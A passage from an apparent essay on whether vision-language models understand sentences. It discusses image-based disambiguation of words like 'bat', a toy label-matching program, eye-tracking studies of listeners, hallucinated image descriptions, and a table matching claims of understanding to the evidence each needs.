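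Failure on sentences that need the image is better evidence, but it can have other causes, such as the strong text prior that limited VGAMT's performance on CoMMuTE. Bender and Koller say their octopus couldn't pick out a word's referent from a set of objects, and the same task would test a model more directly. If a model often failed to match ordinary words to clear pictures, even though its image features distinguished the objects, that would be good evidence that it hadn't learned to connect those words with what the pictures show.

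### Does choosing the right reading show understanding?

There is a good case that using pictures to resolve ambiguity shows something about understanding. A model that translates "bat" correctly with each picture has identified which thing the speaker means, which is part of recovering the speaker's intent. Bender and Koller also write that a system that has learned the meaning of a language can answer questions about pictures, and vision-language models now often do this. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, relating "bat" to wings in one case and to a ball in the other is part of having the concepts.

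But a system could make the same choices in a much simpler way. Imagine a program that recognises objects in a picture and has a list of typical objects for each sense of "bat". The list is glove, helmet, grass and ball for the sports equipment, and wing, fur and cave for the animal. If *L*(*v*) is the set of labels for picture *v* and *A*(*s*) the list for sense *s*, the program chooses the sense with the largest overlap,

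|*L*(*v*) ∩ *A*(*s*)|,

and a text-only translator does the rest.

| Picture | Labels | Sports matches | Animal matches | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A baseball player at the plate | person, glove, helmet, grass | 3 | 0 | *batte* |
| A rescue worker with an injured animal | person, glove, wing, fur | 1 | 2 | *chauve-souris* |
| A baseball player who has picked up the animal | person, glove, helmet, grass, wing, fur | 3 | 2 | *batte* (wrong) |

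With the first two pictures, the program meets the definition of using an image for disambiguation. But nothing in the program corresponds to holding, and it would choose the same sense of "bat" for "He is afraid of the bat." Hardly anyone would say that it understands either sentence. It comes close to Harnad's inert taxonomy.

This shows that passing such a test isn't sufficient for understanding, but it doesn't show that vision-language models work like the program. Nobody gave these models a list for each word, and they handle far more sentences than anyone could list. Bender and Koller similarly argue that a system without meaning would have to memorise endless responses, because people keep finding new things to talk about. The wider the range of new sentences a model handles, the less plausible it is that the model relies on a simple table.

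Pairs of pictures that contain the same objects could also rule out label matching. For "Sam approached the chair with a bag", both pictures could show a person, a chair and a bag, and differ only in where the bag is. A program that only matches labels would give the same answer for both. GPT-4o's results on MUCAR's structurally ambiguous sentences suggest that it does more than match labels, but the evidence would be stronger if every pair were like this.

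Harnad's zebra suggests another test. A researcher could define an invented word using familiar ones, then ask the model which of two pictures fits a sentence containing it. A fixed list would have no entry for the new word, so the model would have to combine what it has learned about the familiar ones.

Accurate translation is limited evidence of understanding. Bender and Koller write that if systems trained only on separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples, became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, their argument would imply that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They recommend testing models on several tasks, since a word's conventional meaning doesn't depend on the task. A model that translates "bat" as *chauve-souris* should also be able to say that the thing in the man's hands is alive and may fly away.

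Broader tests of this kind can support the claim that a model understands in the sense of having certain abilities, which it can have to different degrees, but they can't show that it consciously experiences meaning. Harnad says that even passing all his behavioural tests wouldn't guarantee subjective meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise separate representation from understanding. For example, cells in the visual part of the brain represent edges without understanding what an edge is.

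### How people use a scene

People can use what they see to interpret a sentence before it is finished. *Integration of Visual and Linguistic Information in Spoken Language Comprehension* (Tanenhaus, Spivey-Knowlton and colleagues, 1995) recorded people's eye movements as they followed spoken instructions about real objects. When told to pick up the candy, participants began to look at it 145 milliseconds after the end of the word "candy", on average. Planning an eye movement takes about 200 milliseconds, so they must have identified the candy before the word ended. When a candle was also on the table, the average was 230 milliseconds, because the two words start with the same sounds.

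The main experiment used instructions such as "Put the apple on the towel in the box." When listeners hear "on the towel", they can't yet tell whether the phrase describes where the apple is or where it should go. For comparison, participants also heard the unambiguous "Put the apple that's on the towel in the box."

One scene had an apple on a towel, an empty towel, a box and a pencil. Participants who heard the ambiguous instruction looked at the empty towel in 55% of trials, which suggests that they first took it to be the destination. Participants never looked at it when the instruction was clear. In the other scene, a second apple on a napkin replaced the pencil. "On the towel" then helped identify the right apple, and participants looked at the empty towel no more often with the ambiguous instruction than with the clear one.

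The effect was statistically significant, but the study had only six participants, each with three trials per condition, so 55% is about 10 of 18 trials. The ambiguity was also brief, because "in the box" soon resolved it. The closest test of a model is therefore simultaneous translation rather than CoMMuTE, whose sentences remain ambiguous to the end. The results also show that people's first interpretation can be wrong even when they can see the scene.

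People don't need a picture to translate most captions, however. The German translators of Multi30K worked without the photographs, and Frank and colleagues found that most of the translations needed no change. An answer unaffected by the picture therefore doesn't by itself show a lack of grounding. The translators' words were connected to the world because they had learned what dogs and streets are long before they translated the captions.

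A fair comparison would give people and models the same sentences, pictures and instructions, including some items without a picture. People who had to answer a multiple-choice question without its picture would guess too, so scoring above chance without the picture doesn't distinguish models from people. But people would probably ask for the missing picture rather than describe it in detail.

### The evidence each claim needs

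Models can write fluent descriptions of pictures that nobody sent, so neither a description nor written reasoning shows that a model used an image. Asadi and colleagues point out that a picture can get lost inside an automated workflow, where other programs may pass on the invented findings as real. They propose comparing a model's answer with the answer it gives without the picture. In a companion study, they report that a system with such checks eliminated invented descriptions of heart images without losing diagnostic accuracy, although its component models still described missing images when used alone.

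Such a check can raise false alarms, because a correct answer may be the same with and without the picture. A better way to verify that an image arrived would be to ask about a detail the model couldn't guess, such as a random code printed in a corner. A correct answer still wouldn't show that the model used the image for its diagnosis.

The table lists increasingly ambitious claims with the least evidence that would support each. Each test needs enough items to rule out chance.

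| Claim | Least evidence needed | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| The model received a readable image | It reports a visible detail that it couldn't guess | Ask for a random code in the image |
| The output depends on the image | The output changes more between images than between repeated runs with the same image | Swap or remove the image and keep the text |
| The image's content improves the output | The congruent image improves the score over no image, and a random image doesn't | Compare no image, the congruent image and random images |
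| The model uses the image to resolve this kind of ambiguity | It gets both readings right, each with its own picture | Contrastive test with vision-needed sentences |
| The model uses relations in the scene as well as object labels | It gets both readings right when the pictures contain the same objects | Contrastive test in which only the relation between the objects changes |
| The model connects a word with what it refers to | It identifies the referent in varied new pictures; on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, training must also have selected the relevant internal states for carrying information about the world | Identification tests, together with studies of the training and the internal states |
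| The model understands the sentence, in the sense of an ability | It translates the sentence, answers questions about it and draws the right conclusions, and does the same for new sentences | Several tasks with the same sentences, including invented words and changed scenes |
| The model understands the sentence, in the sense of conscious experience | No agreed evidence | None of the tests above |
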